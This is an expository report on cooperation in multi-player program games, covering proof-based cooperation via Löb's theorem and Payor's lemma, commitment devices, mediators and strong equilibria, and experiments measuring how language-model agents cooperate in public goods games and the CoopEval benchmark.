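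If player 1 switches to a program that defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, so the other two defect and she gets 2. If she switches to a program that cooperates but is too obscure for the other programs to prove that it does, she gets 1. Neither change raises her payoff, so the three programs are in equilibrium.

In the transfer game, player 1's program also has to find out who deviated, and idealised programs can do this with a second use of Löb's theorem. Suppose that all three programs cooperate if there is a proof of *x*. If there isn't, players 2 and 3 defect, and player 1's program asks about each of them whether there is a proof of the following statement:

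> If there is a proof that all three cooperate, this player cooperates.

Player 1's program then takes 3 units from the player for whom no such proof exists. Suppose player 2 submits a program that defects. Player 3's program defects in response, but its code still guarantees the statement about player 3, so that statement has a proof. The same is true of player 1's program. If the statement about player 2 also had a proof, the three together would give □*x* → *x*, and by Löb's theorem all three would cooperate. But player 2 defects, so the statement about player 2 has no proof. Player 1's program therefore takes from player 2, who gets 5 instead of 6.

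Unlike simulation, the proof-based approach needs no record of earlier rounds. But if proofs are limited in length, player 1's program might fail to find a proof about an innocent player whose program is merely complicated, and it could then punish the wrong player.

### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch gives a simpler proof for groups, using a lemma by James Payor. The programs use a slightly different rule. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, in the narrow sense that if there is a proof that all three cooperate, then they do (□*x* → *x*). The players may use different axioms, as long as these include Peano arithmetic. When their axioms differ, "there is a proof" means that each player's axioms provide one.

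If all three programs follow this rule, then □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Payor's lemma is that *x* follows from this alone. The table gives the proof, with the symbols and most of the wording from *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023).

| Line | Statement | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If all three cooperate, the group is trustworthy. | An "if … then" statement is true whenever its second half is. |
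| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If there is a proof that all three cooperate, there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. | Line 1 has a proof, which we can add to any proof of *x*. |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, all three cooperate. | This is the programs' rule. |
| 4 | □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | There is a proof that the group is trustworthy. | Lines 1 to 4 are that proof. |
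| 6 | *x* | All three cooperate. | Lines 3 and 5 |

The proof takes six lines, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem, and it doesn't need the artificial statement *L*. But by Löb's theorem, a proof that the group is trustworthy exists exactly when a proof that all three cooperate does, so with unlimited proofs both rules produce cooperation in the same cases. *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes a similar point, treating both results as conditions under which a statement is provable. The shorter proof would be an advantage for programs with limited time, but the discussion under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* contains only a rough sketch of a version for them.

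### One unconditional defector

Suppose players 1 and 2 submit such programs but player 3 always defects. Then *x* is false. Under the first rule, players 1 and 2 defect because there is no proof that player 3 cooperates.

Under Payor's rule, since *x* is false, "if there is a proof of *x*, then *x*" amounts to "there is no proof of *x*", which is true. The programs can't prove this, because they would be proving that a false statement has no proof, and so that their own axioms are consistent. Players 1 and 2 therefore find no proof and defect, and all three players get 2. This answers a commenter on Critch's post who worried that the programs might find a proof and cooperate with a defector.

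In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, players 1 and 2 lose nothing by this. If they cooperated with each other anyway, they would still get 2 each, and player 3 would get 4. The result depends on this game's payoffs, where a cooperator gives up 1 unit and each of the others gains 1. If each of the others gained more than the cooperator gave up, players 1 and 2 would do better by cooperating with each other, even if player 3 defected.

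Patrick LaVictoire described a game of this kind in 2011. Each player either gives 3 units to each of the other two or keeps 2 for herself.

| Number of defectors | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 2 |

When one program defects unconditionally, the other two get 3 each if they both cooperate and 2 each if they both defect. But their cooperation also raises the defector's payoff from 2 to 8.

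### What happens to a tolerant population

LaVictoire imagined a large population that plays this game in random groups of three. The players can read one another's source code, and each player's payoff is its number of children, who inherit its program. Some players always defect. Others are conditional cooperators, who choose as if their choice also determined the choice of everyone who reasons the same way. They cooperate if at least one of the other two is also a conditional cooperator, since each of them then has more children than if they all defected.

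If a share *p* of the population are conditional cooperators, the average numbers of children are

$$\text{conditional cooperators: } 2 + 2p + 2p^2, \qquad \text{defectors: } 2 + 6p^2.$$

Cooperators do better when *p* is below 1/2 and defectors do better when it is above, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. Everyone then averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 if there were no defectors. Small changes in the payoffs can make the outcome much worse. If a cooperator gives 201 units to each of the others and a defector keeps 200, defectors eventually outnumber cooperators by 100 to 1.

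A third type, the CliqueBot, cooperates only if both other players are copies of itself. Three CliqueBots playing together get 6 each, and a defector gains nothing from a CliqueBot. From any starting mixture, CliqueBots eventually drive out the other two types.

This looked like a paradox, because the conditional cooperators were supposed to be the more sophisticated reasoners. Readers objected that the cooperators hadn't failed at anything. Each wanted as many children of her own as possible, and refusing to cooperate beside a defector would have given her 2 instead of 3. They would have had more descendants if all of them had been stricter, but they didn't care about later generations. LaVictoire confirmed that this was the intended solution.

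The follow-up, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, uses the example to defend judging actions by their consequences. If the conditional cooperators also care about their distant descendants, they cooperate only when both other players are of their own kind. They then crowd out the defectors and have at least an even chance against CliqueBots. The paper argues that critics who think this way of judging leads to disaster may be imagining someone who considers only immediate consequences.

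### Strict or tolerant?

Programs that rely on proofs can also be strict or tolerant. A strict program cooperates only if it finds a proof that both of the others cooperate, while a tolerant one needs a proof that at least one of them does. In LaVictoire's game, three programs of the same type cooperate with one another, but the two types respond differently to a player who switches to always defecting.

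| Rule the programs follow | Nobody switches | One player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 each | 2 for the defector, 2 for each of the others |
| Tolerant | 6 each | 8 for the defector, 3 for each of the others |

Three strict programs are in equilibrium because a player who switches to defection loses 4 units. Three tolerant programs are not, because a player who switches gains 2. But one defector and two tolerant programs are in equilibrium. If either tolerant player also defected, the other would stop cooperating, and the player who switched would get 2 instead of 3. So tolerance can preserve some cooperation, but each player would rather be the defector.

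Strictness is therefore the better rule if it can affect which programs the others submit or, as in LaVictoire's population, how common defectors become. It is worse if the third player would defect whatever the others did, for example because her program is faulty, since the other two then lose 1 unit each by refusing to cooperate, without deterring anyone. As with accidental defections, this problem grows with the size of the group.

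Like CliqueBots, strict programs that use proofs refuse to support a defector, but they can also cooperate with partners that are written differently. By contrast, if a population contained two slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the more common version would drive out the other.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, especially when the length of the proofs matters. Duclaux and colleagues have therefore formalised the two-player theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, but readers have to trust only ten definitions, because Lean checks the rest.

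Critch assumed that a proof system can confirm one of its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove that their system satisfies a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that this bound is enough for two programs to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues also settle an open question by showing that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two programs meet. DupocBot, a FairBot with limited proofs, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects.

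The argument relies on symmetry. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the exchanged statement. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because CupodBot would then defect, and DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates.

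Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the more generous of the two programs. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Three programs that each cooperated unless they found a proof that another one defects would also all defect. A group that wants to cooperate therefore has to use programs that defect by default and look for proofs of cooperation.

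Of the 78 pairings of the 12 programs in the main list, 9 remain undecided. In these, one program has to prove that another program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit on length. PrudentBot has this problem even with a copy of itself. The idealised version avoids this by using a stronger set of axioms for its second proof, but a program whose proofs are limited in length can only search for longer.

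### When programs know less about each other

For the experiments with partial information mentioned earlier, Duclaux and colleagues used eight two-player programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and an unconditional defector. Each program received a probability for every program that its opponent might be. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would normally cooperate with was high enough. The researchers varied this threshold, which they call caution, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the information removed. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common.

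Cooperation appeared quite suddenly as transparency increased. When the programs required a probability of 80%, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation was also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures are for information about how programs behave, and information about their code gave similar results. With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

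These results depend on the choice of programs and on how the undecided pairings turn out. If the missing proofs fit within the limit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cooperation no longer appears at a single point.

The framework covers only two players, so it doesn't include a free rider who benefits from cooperation between two others. An extension to three would have to specify whether programs are strict or tolerant, and how they identify a deviator when proofs are limited in length. Partial information would also be harder to use, because a strict program needs enough evidence about both of the others. If it requires an 80% probability that both will cooperate, and its information about them is independent, it needs a probability of about 89% for each. A tolerant program could cooperate on weaker evidence, but a population of tolerant programs would also support more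 defectors.

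## Mediators, binding commitments and players who deviate together

A program is only one way for a player to bind herself in advance. A shop can promise to match any competitor's price, and each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer known to be flexible or tough. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) treats all these as commitment devices. Each player picks a device, and the chosen devices determine the actions.

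### What a device may depend on

Conditional promises can contradict each other. Suppose two shops both sell the same product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a device respond to the other player's device, but not to the action that device chooses. In the example, each shop could promise to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement, and both would then charge $450. Nigel Howard tackled the same problem in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy, in which the rules at each level respond to the rules one level below, but few people applied his model.

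The devices are voluntary, in that a player can always choose an ordinary action without committing to anything. No device can respond to which action she chose. In the divorce example, flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, both sides hiring a flexible lawyer is an equilibrium.

The theorem is that, for any two-player game, a single set of devices can sustain every individually rational combination of payoffs that the players could achieve by randomizing jointly. In the proof, each device consists of a proposed plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as a lottery draw to carry out the plan. If the plans differ, each player takes her fallback action. As with the random bits in Fortnow's programs, the draw is fair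 if either player picks her number at random.

This matters when cooperation means taking turns. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they randomise separately, the highest equal payoff is 3.125 each. With the lottery, they average 5 each, and fighting is the fallback.

For more than two players, Kalai and colleagues only remark that the same technique works if the punishers choose their actions by a joint lottery. A player may then have to accept a payoff as low as her correlated minimax value.

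### A mediator for three players

A mediator asks each player for permission to act on her behalf. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues define it in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* as a list with one entry for every group of players who might delegate. Each entry specifies how the mediator will choose actions for that group, and the choice may be random. Players who don't delegate choose their own actions, and the mediator needs to know only who has delegated.

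With three players, the list has seven entries. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for everyone if all three delegate, and defect for any smaller group that delegates. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

| What players 2 and 3 do | She delegates | She defects herself | She cooperates herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both delegate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One delegates, the other defects | 2 | 2 | 1 |
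| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both cooperate without delegating | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other two delegate. But it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect without the mediator, because a player who expects the other two to defect gets a payoff of 2 whether she delegates or not.

A promise of a small payment can remove this bad equilibrium. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz describes a second kind of mediator, who can't act for anyone but can make credible promises to pay. In his example, two users each choose between a fast server and a slow one. The mediator gets them to use different servers by promising payments that it would owe only if they chose the same one. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody could promise 0.1 units to any player who delegates when not everyone does. Delegating would then be strictly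 better in every row of the table, so all three would delegate and nobody would have to pay.

A mediator can choose actions for the players who use it, as well as advise them. In a three-player version of an example from Davis and colleagues, each player runs a computing job on one of two machines. A player on the slow machine always loses 1.1 units. A player on the fast machine loses nothing unless all three use it, in which case each loses 1. Each player does better on the fast machine whatever the others do, so all three use it and lose 1. A mediator can pick one player at random for the slow machine and put the others on the fast one, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.37 each. If a player stays out, the mediator puts the other two on the fast machine, and the player who stayed out loses at least 1. An adviser who couldn't choose for the players would fail, because a player told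 to use the slow machine would ignore the advice.

A mediator can't always achieve the best outcome. Davis and colleagues find cases with two jobs of different sizes in which even the best mediated equilibrium is about 21% worse than the optimum.

### Promises of payment

A contract that makes defectors pay the others can also sustain cooperation, but the players first have to adopt it. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study games in which each player separately announces binding promises of payment before the game.

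With two players this can fail. In one of their examples, two people can each contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, she gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promised the other 2 units for contributing, both would contribute. But either player can do better by paying the other just over 1 unit to contribute alone, which leaves the payer with almost 3.

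The result depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0, the same trick yields at most 4 − 1 = 3, which is no more than mutual cooperation pays, so cooperation can survive. It can also survive in the two-player game described at the start, where the trick yields at most 3 − 1 = 2. Tewolde and colleagues' summary of Jackson and Wilkie, that such promises don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, is therefore too broad.

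A third player makes promises more effective. Suppose player 1 commits herself to cooperating by promising to pay each of the others a large sum *M* if she defects. If there were only one other player, that player could cancel the commitment by promising to pay *M* back. With two, either would have to pay back 2*M* after receiving only *M*. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, binding promises can support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than in some equilibrium of the original game. This result covers full cooperation in the three-player prisoner's dilemma but not in the transfer game, where at least one of players 2 and 3 would lose by moving from any equilibrium to full cooperation.

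In the transfer game, a contract can compensate players 2 and 3. Full cooperation raises the group's total from 16 to 18, and player 1 receives all of the benefit. Suppose the contract requires player 1 to pay 2.5 units to each of the others who cooperates, requires each defector to pay her 3, and forbids her to take anything from either of them. Player 2 then gets 8.5 if she cooperates and 11 − 3 = 8 if she defects. With full cooperation, the three players get 1, 8.5 and 8.5, compared with 0, 8 and 8 if players 2 and 3 defect and player 1 does nothing.

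### When two players leave together

All of these arrangements are designed to stop one player from deviating. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, strong equilibrium, which also rules out profitable deviations by groups. A combination of strategies *a* is a strong equilibrium if, for every coalition *S* and every joint strategy $b_S$ its members could switch to,

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) \le u_i(a) \quad \text{for at least one member } i \text{ of } S.$$

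In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together. The three-player prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect, and all three players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

With the mediator described above, it does have one. If two players leave, the mediator defects for the third. The pair then gets a total of 4 units whatever they do, because a cooperator gives up 1 and her partner gains 1. They would have had 6 by delegating, so they lose even if they can pay each other. All three can't get more than the 9 units they already have.

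Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, study when this is possible in general. According to Tennenholtz, they prove two results about symmetric games, in which all the players are in the same position. The first is that if the number of players is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), a mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff without giving any coalition of up to *k* players a reason to leave. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so the result would cover coalitions of up to five there, although members can't hand their votes to a mediator.

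The reason is easiest to see with four players and coalitions of two. If one pair could guarantee itself more than half of the group's best total, then by symmetry the other pair could do so at the same time, and together they would get more than the best total, which is impossible. So a mediator who shares the best total equally can always threaten to hold a deviating pair to no more than its share.

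With three players, one is left over and the argument fails. Suppose each player names one of the others, and two players who name each other get 3 each while everyone else gets 0. A mediator who treats the players equally can give each of them at most 2 on average, but any two can leave the mediator, name each other and get 3 each.

The second result covers some of these cases. It applies to symmetric games that are balanced, which for three players means that no pair can guarantee itself more than two thirds of the best total. The three-player prisoner's dilemma qualifies because a pair can guarantee itself only 4 units out of 9, but the naming game does not, because a pair can guarantee itself the whole total.

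Promises of payment offer less protection against coalitions. Player 1's promise to pay *M* to each of the others binds her because neither can afford to cancel it alone, but together they can, since they receive 2*M*. Jackson and Wilkie expect that allowing coalitions of all players but one would often bring back the problems of the two-player case.

In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz set an even stricter standard, that no group should gain by leaving the mediator, whatever the remaining players do. They find that a mediator who sees only who delegates can hardly ever meet this standard outside the two-player prisoner's dilemma, so they mostly study mediators who see every player's action. For games with two or three players, they give an efficient method for finding such a mediator if one exists.

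The three-player prisoner's dilemma only just meets this standard too. If player 3 stays out, the mediator defects for players 1 and 2, who could do no better as a pair without it. In LaVictoire's game, the mediator must again choose between strictness and tolerance. If it defects for players 1 and 2 when player 3 defects, they would do better to leave and cooperate with each other, but if it cooperates for them, player 3 gains by staying out.

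### The transfer game

In the transfer game, a mediator can easily deter any one player. If player 2 stays out, it plays P2 for player 1 and defects for player 3, which holds player 2 to 5. The danger is that players 2 and 3 leave together. (Without side payments, a coalition that includes player 1 is no threat, because she can never get more than the 6 units she has under full cooperation.)

Suppose players 2 and 3 defect with probabilities *x* and *y*, and player 1 moves *t* units from player 3 to player 2 on average, where *t* is between −3 and 3. Their expected payoffs are

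$$u_2 = 6 + 5x - 3y + t, \qquad u_3 = 6 + 5y - 3x - t.$$

If player 1 does nothing, or takes from player 2 or player 3 at random, *t* is 0. Players 2 and 3 can then both defect and get 8 each. Tennenholtz's program always punishes player 2 first, so *t* is −3. If both always defect, player 2 gets only 5, but they can share the gain more evenly by having player 3 defect one time in ten.

| Player 1's response | *x* | *y* | Player 2 | Player 3 |
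|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Takes from 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Takes from 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes from 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 0.5 |

The pair has a profitable deviation like this against any fixed value of *t*, so a mediator who sees only that players 2 and 3 have left can't make full cooperation a strong equilibrium.

Player 1 can do better if she can see *x* and *y* before she responds. Taking from player 2 fails to hold player 2 to 6 or less only if 5*x* − 3*y* is more than 3, and taking from player 3 fails to hold player 3 to 6 or less only if 5*y* − 3*x* is more than 3. Both can fail only if 2(*x* + *y*) is more than 6, which is impossible because *x* and *y* are at most 1. So player 1 can always hold one of them to 6 or less. For example, if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.1, she takes from player 3, so player 3 would never have agreed to the plan.

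To do this, she has to see the probabilities and not just the actions. Suppose players 2 and 3 secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide which one of them defects. They share 14 units either way, and whoever defects gets at least 8 of them, even if player 1 takes from the defector. So whatever rule player 1 follows, the pair can bias the coin so that each averages 7. The same trick works against a program that reads the other programs, if the pair toss the coin before deciding which programs to submit.

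These deviations require the pair to trust each other. When player 1 takes from player 2, the plan that gives the pair 7.7 and 6.5 relies on player 3 cooperating nine times in ten, although she would get 11 by always defecting. Player 2 is already defecting all the time, so she can't deter player 3. Choosing other probabilities wouldn't remove the need for trust, because player 3 can always secure 11 and the pair's payoffs total at most 16, which leaves player 2 with at most 5. So if the pair can't enforce its own agreement, always taking from player 2 is an adequate response to a joint deviation. Doing nothing is inadequate, because mutual defection then gives each of them 8 and needs no enforcement.

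Strong equilibrium rules out any outcome from which a coalition could jointly deviate to the benefit of all its members, even if one of them would then gain by betraying the others. This standard is reasonable when coalitions can make binding agreements, but very demanding when they can't.

If players 2 and 3 can also pay each other, no threat from player 1 can deter them from defecting together. Her transfers only move units from one of them to the other, so together they gain 2(*x* + *y*) units whatever she does. If both defect and she takes from player 2, player 2 gets 5 units and player 3 gets 11. Player 3 can then pay 3 units to player 2, which leaves them with 8 each.

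Player 1 could try to stop players 2 and 3 from leaving by offering a contract like the one above, which gives them a total of 17 units, 1 more than they can get by leaving. But players 1 and 2 would then have only 9.5 units between them. They would have at least 11 to share if they left together, with player 2 defecting and player 1 taking 3 units from player 3.

| Pair | What they do | Total they can secure |
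|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Both defect | 16 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 defects, 1 takes from 3 | 11 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 defects, 1 takes from 2 | 11 |

If any two players can make binding agreements and pay each other, every arrangement in the transfer game leaves some pair with a reason to break away. To satisfy all three pairs, the pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 38. That sum counts each player twice, because each belongs to two pairs, so the group would need at least 19 units, and it never has more than 18.

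### Commitments that clash

Even if nobody wants to leave an agreement, the players may commit to different ones. Suppose that in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a contract takes effect only if all three sign it, and otherwise everyone defects and gets 2. Before the others act, player 1 irrevocably commits to signing only a contract under which they always cooperate and she defects nine times in ten. That contract would give her 3.9 and the others 2.1 each. Players 2 and 3 do better by signing than by refusing, so committing first is an advantage.

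If player 2 makes the same kind of commitment at the same time, neither contract can take effect. Suppose player 3 will sign anything, and players 1 and 2 each either insist on their own contract or accept whatever the other proposes. If neither insists, all three players sign a contract for full cooperation.

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists | 2, 2 | 3.9, 2.1 |
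| Player 1 is flexible | 2.1, 3.9 | 3, 3 |

Each wants to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. There is also an equilibrium in which each chooses at random, insisting 90% of the time. Their demands then clash 81% of the time, and each averages only 2.19. They clash so often because giving in to such a greedy demand is worth only 0.1 more than no agreement.

Kalai and colleagues suggest settling rival claims with a lottery that the players run themselves. In their example, two people both want something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One person wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. Three players could do the same by each choosing 0, 1 or 2, adding the numbers and using the remainder after division by 3 to determine the winner. Even two players working together couldn't bias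 the result against the third.

In the prisoner's dilemma, such a lottery over the three players' greedy contracts would give each of them 2.7 on average, which is better than a clash but worse than full cooperation. In the transfer game, a lottery need not waste any of the total payoff. If player 2 insists on an arrangement in which she gets 6.9 and player 3 gets 5.1, and player 3 insists on the reverse, tossing a coin gives each of them 6 on average.

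A lottery helps only if the players agree to it before they commit to anything else. Player 1 can't accept one if she has already committed to signing only her own contract. Kalai and colleagues think that players who can talk beforehand will probably settle on the same contract, as people usually do in practice. But in their model, all the players choose their devices at the same time, so it doesn't cover a race to commit first. They leave gradual or partly hidden commitments to later work.

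Another approach is to let an outsider design the commitment procedure. Xiong (2018) proves in a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, that a suitable procedure can always achieve a Pareto-efficient outcome, whereas the folk theorem for commitment devices also allows inefficient ones. Efficiency rules out a clash but doesn't determine who gets the larger share. For example, it is efficient for player 1 always to defect while the others always cooperate, since any change that helped one of the others would hurt player 1. The players might therefore disagree about the procedure just as they disagreed about the contract. Tewolde and colleagues have the players propose mediators or contracts and then vote on them, with ties broken at random. This works only if no player has committed herself before the vote.

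A player could also reduce the risk of a clash by committing to a minimum payoff instead of a particular contract. If all three players would sign any contract that paid them at least 2.5, they could all accept many different contracts. But a player who knew that the others had set this minimum could demand a contract that paid them only 2.5 each. The contract could let her defect half the time while they always cooperated, which would pay her 3.5.

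## What AI agents do in these games

Program games describe some AI agents almost literally. Someone who uses an AI agent to negotiate or trade has handed the decision to software. Other agents could read part of that software, such as its code or its prompt (the agent's written instructions). A developer can also run the same model with the same prompt for many users, so two agents can be exact copies, as CliqueBot requires. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds that outsiders can inspect and test a program before it acts, which is much harder with a neural network.

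The theory fits most current agents badly because they rely on large language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read as a strategy. Programs could still compare two sets of weights, but many developers keep theirs secret. Proving how such a system will behave is not feasible, and it is difficult even for ordinary code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls formal verification of an opponent's program hopeless in practice. He recalls a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received one another's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

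The theory also assumes that the program a player submits is the one that acts. In practice, an agent's owner could show the other players a cooperative prompt and then run a different one. To prevent this, someone all the players trust would have to run the programs or check which ones are running. In the experiments below on programs, contracts and mediators, the researchers' setup carries out every commitment, so the experiments test how well language models use commitments that are already binding.

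### Groups that can punish

Most earlier experiments gave agents no way to commit themselves. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the agents failed to work out the long-term effects of taking too much.

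GovSim had no costly punishment, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included it in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members split it equally. Members of only one of the groups could then spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave the target 1 token or took 3 away. An agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all 20 tokens, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

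| Players | Contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but relied almost entirely on rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned the most of the nine models and settings tested. The most successful people in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues also tended not to punish.

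The result for o3-mini shows how expensive punishment can be. Its contributions alone would have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens a round. The agents earned 37, less than if they had all done nothing. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. (This is a single run, so the exact figure means little.)

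The models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini and o3-mini, contributed less on average than the others. Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose cooperation declined often justified free riding by appealing to Nash equilibrium or their own payoff. These models are now old, and Tewolde and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds among the newer models they tested, as described below.

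*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested another old family of models, Qwen 2.5, in a four-player public goods game with ten rounds. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every player, and in one version players could pay to punish each other. That option raises contributions among people, but it didn't increase cooperation among these models at any size. A possible reason is that the models hardly adapted to what happened during a game, so the threat of punishment didn't deter them. Without punishment, people's contributions fall over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and the models didn't defect even when they knew which round was the last.

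Newer simulations of shared resources let agents make or enforce rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), ten agents can punish anyone who takes more than the group's norm allows. The paper deliberately uses settings close to the point where cooperation collapses, so that enforcement would make a visible difference. This is a sensible way to study a rule, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about other settings.

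In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote rules for a GovSim fishery and voted on them, and the software then put the rules into effect. When fish were plentiful, this process raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of communities in which all five agents survived. When the harvest was too small to support all five, the advantage disappeared.

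### Six models, four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of sustaining cooperation in their benchmark, CoopEval. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models' developers have since released stronger ones. The agents played three two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other. They also played the three-player prisoner's dilemma with halved payoffs.

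Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that models couldn't recognise the game by name. Agents chose a probability for each action, and the software then picked an action at random using those probabilities. The researchers ran every possible combination of models three times under most conditions, and each model made more than 8,000 decisions in total.

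The four mechanisms were:

- **Repetition.** The same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Each agent meets new partners in every round and sees what they did in recent rounds. In a fuller version, it also sees what those partners' earlier partners had done, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Each agent proposes a mediator, the group votes, and each agent then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
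- **Contracts.** Each agent proposes a set of payments that depend on the players' actions. The group votes, and the agents decide whether to accept the winning contract before they play.

Without a mechanism, five of the six models almost always defected in all four games. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games but defected about 80% of the time in the three-player game. Models that don't reason at length defected just as consistently as those that do. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers now train both kinds on text from reasoning models.

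The next table gives the results in this report's payoffs for the three-player prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection yields 2 and full cooperation yields 3. The last two columns show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved before selection, with the two-player prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, three players | After selection for payoff | Share of possible gain, three players | Share of possible gain, two players |
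|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.00 | 3% | 10% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 2.10 | – | 10% | 36% |
| Reputation, simple version | 2.17 | – | 17% | 41% |
| Repetition | 2.33 | 2.99 | 33% | 77% |
| Mediation | 2.47 | 3.00 | 47% | 83% |
| Contracts | 2.88 | 3.00 | 88% | 84% |

Adding a third player cut the benefit of repetition by more than half. The incentives can't explain this, because grim trigger deters defection in both games once the discount factor reaches 1/2, and the agents expected another round with a probability of 80%. One likely cause is that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the three-player game. If players are drawn at random from the six models, at least one of these three appears in 75% of pairs and 87.5% of three-player groups.

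Mediation also worked less well in the three-player game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The mediators that agents proposed were less likely to make delegation an equilibrium, mainly because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 proposed poor ones, and the agents agreed less often on a proposal they could all approve. Even a well-designed mediator worked only if all three agents delegated, and GPT-4o and Qwen didn't do so reliably. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best action whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

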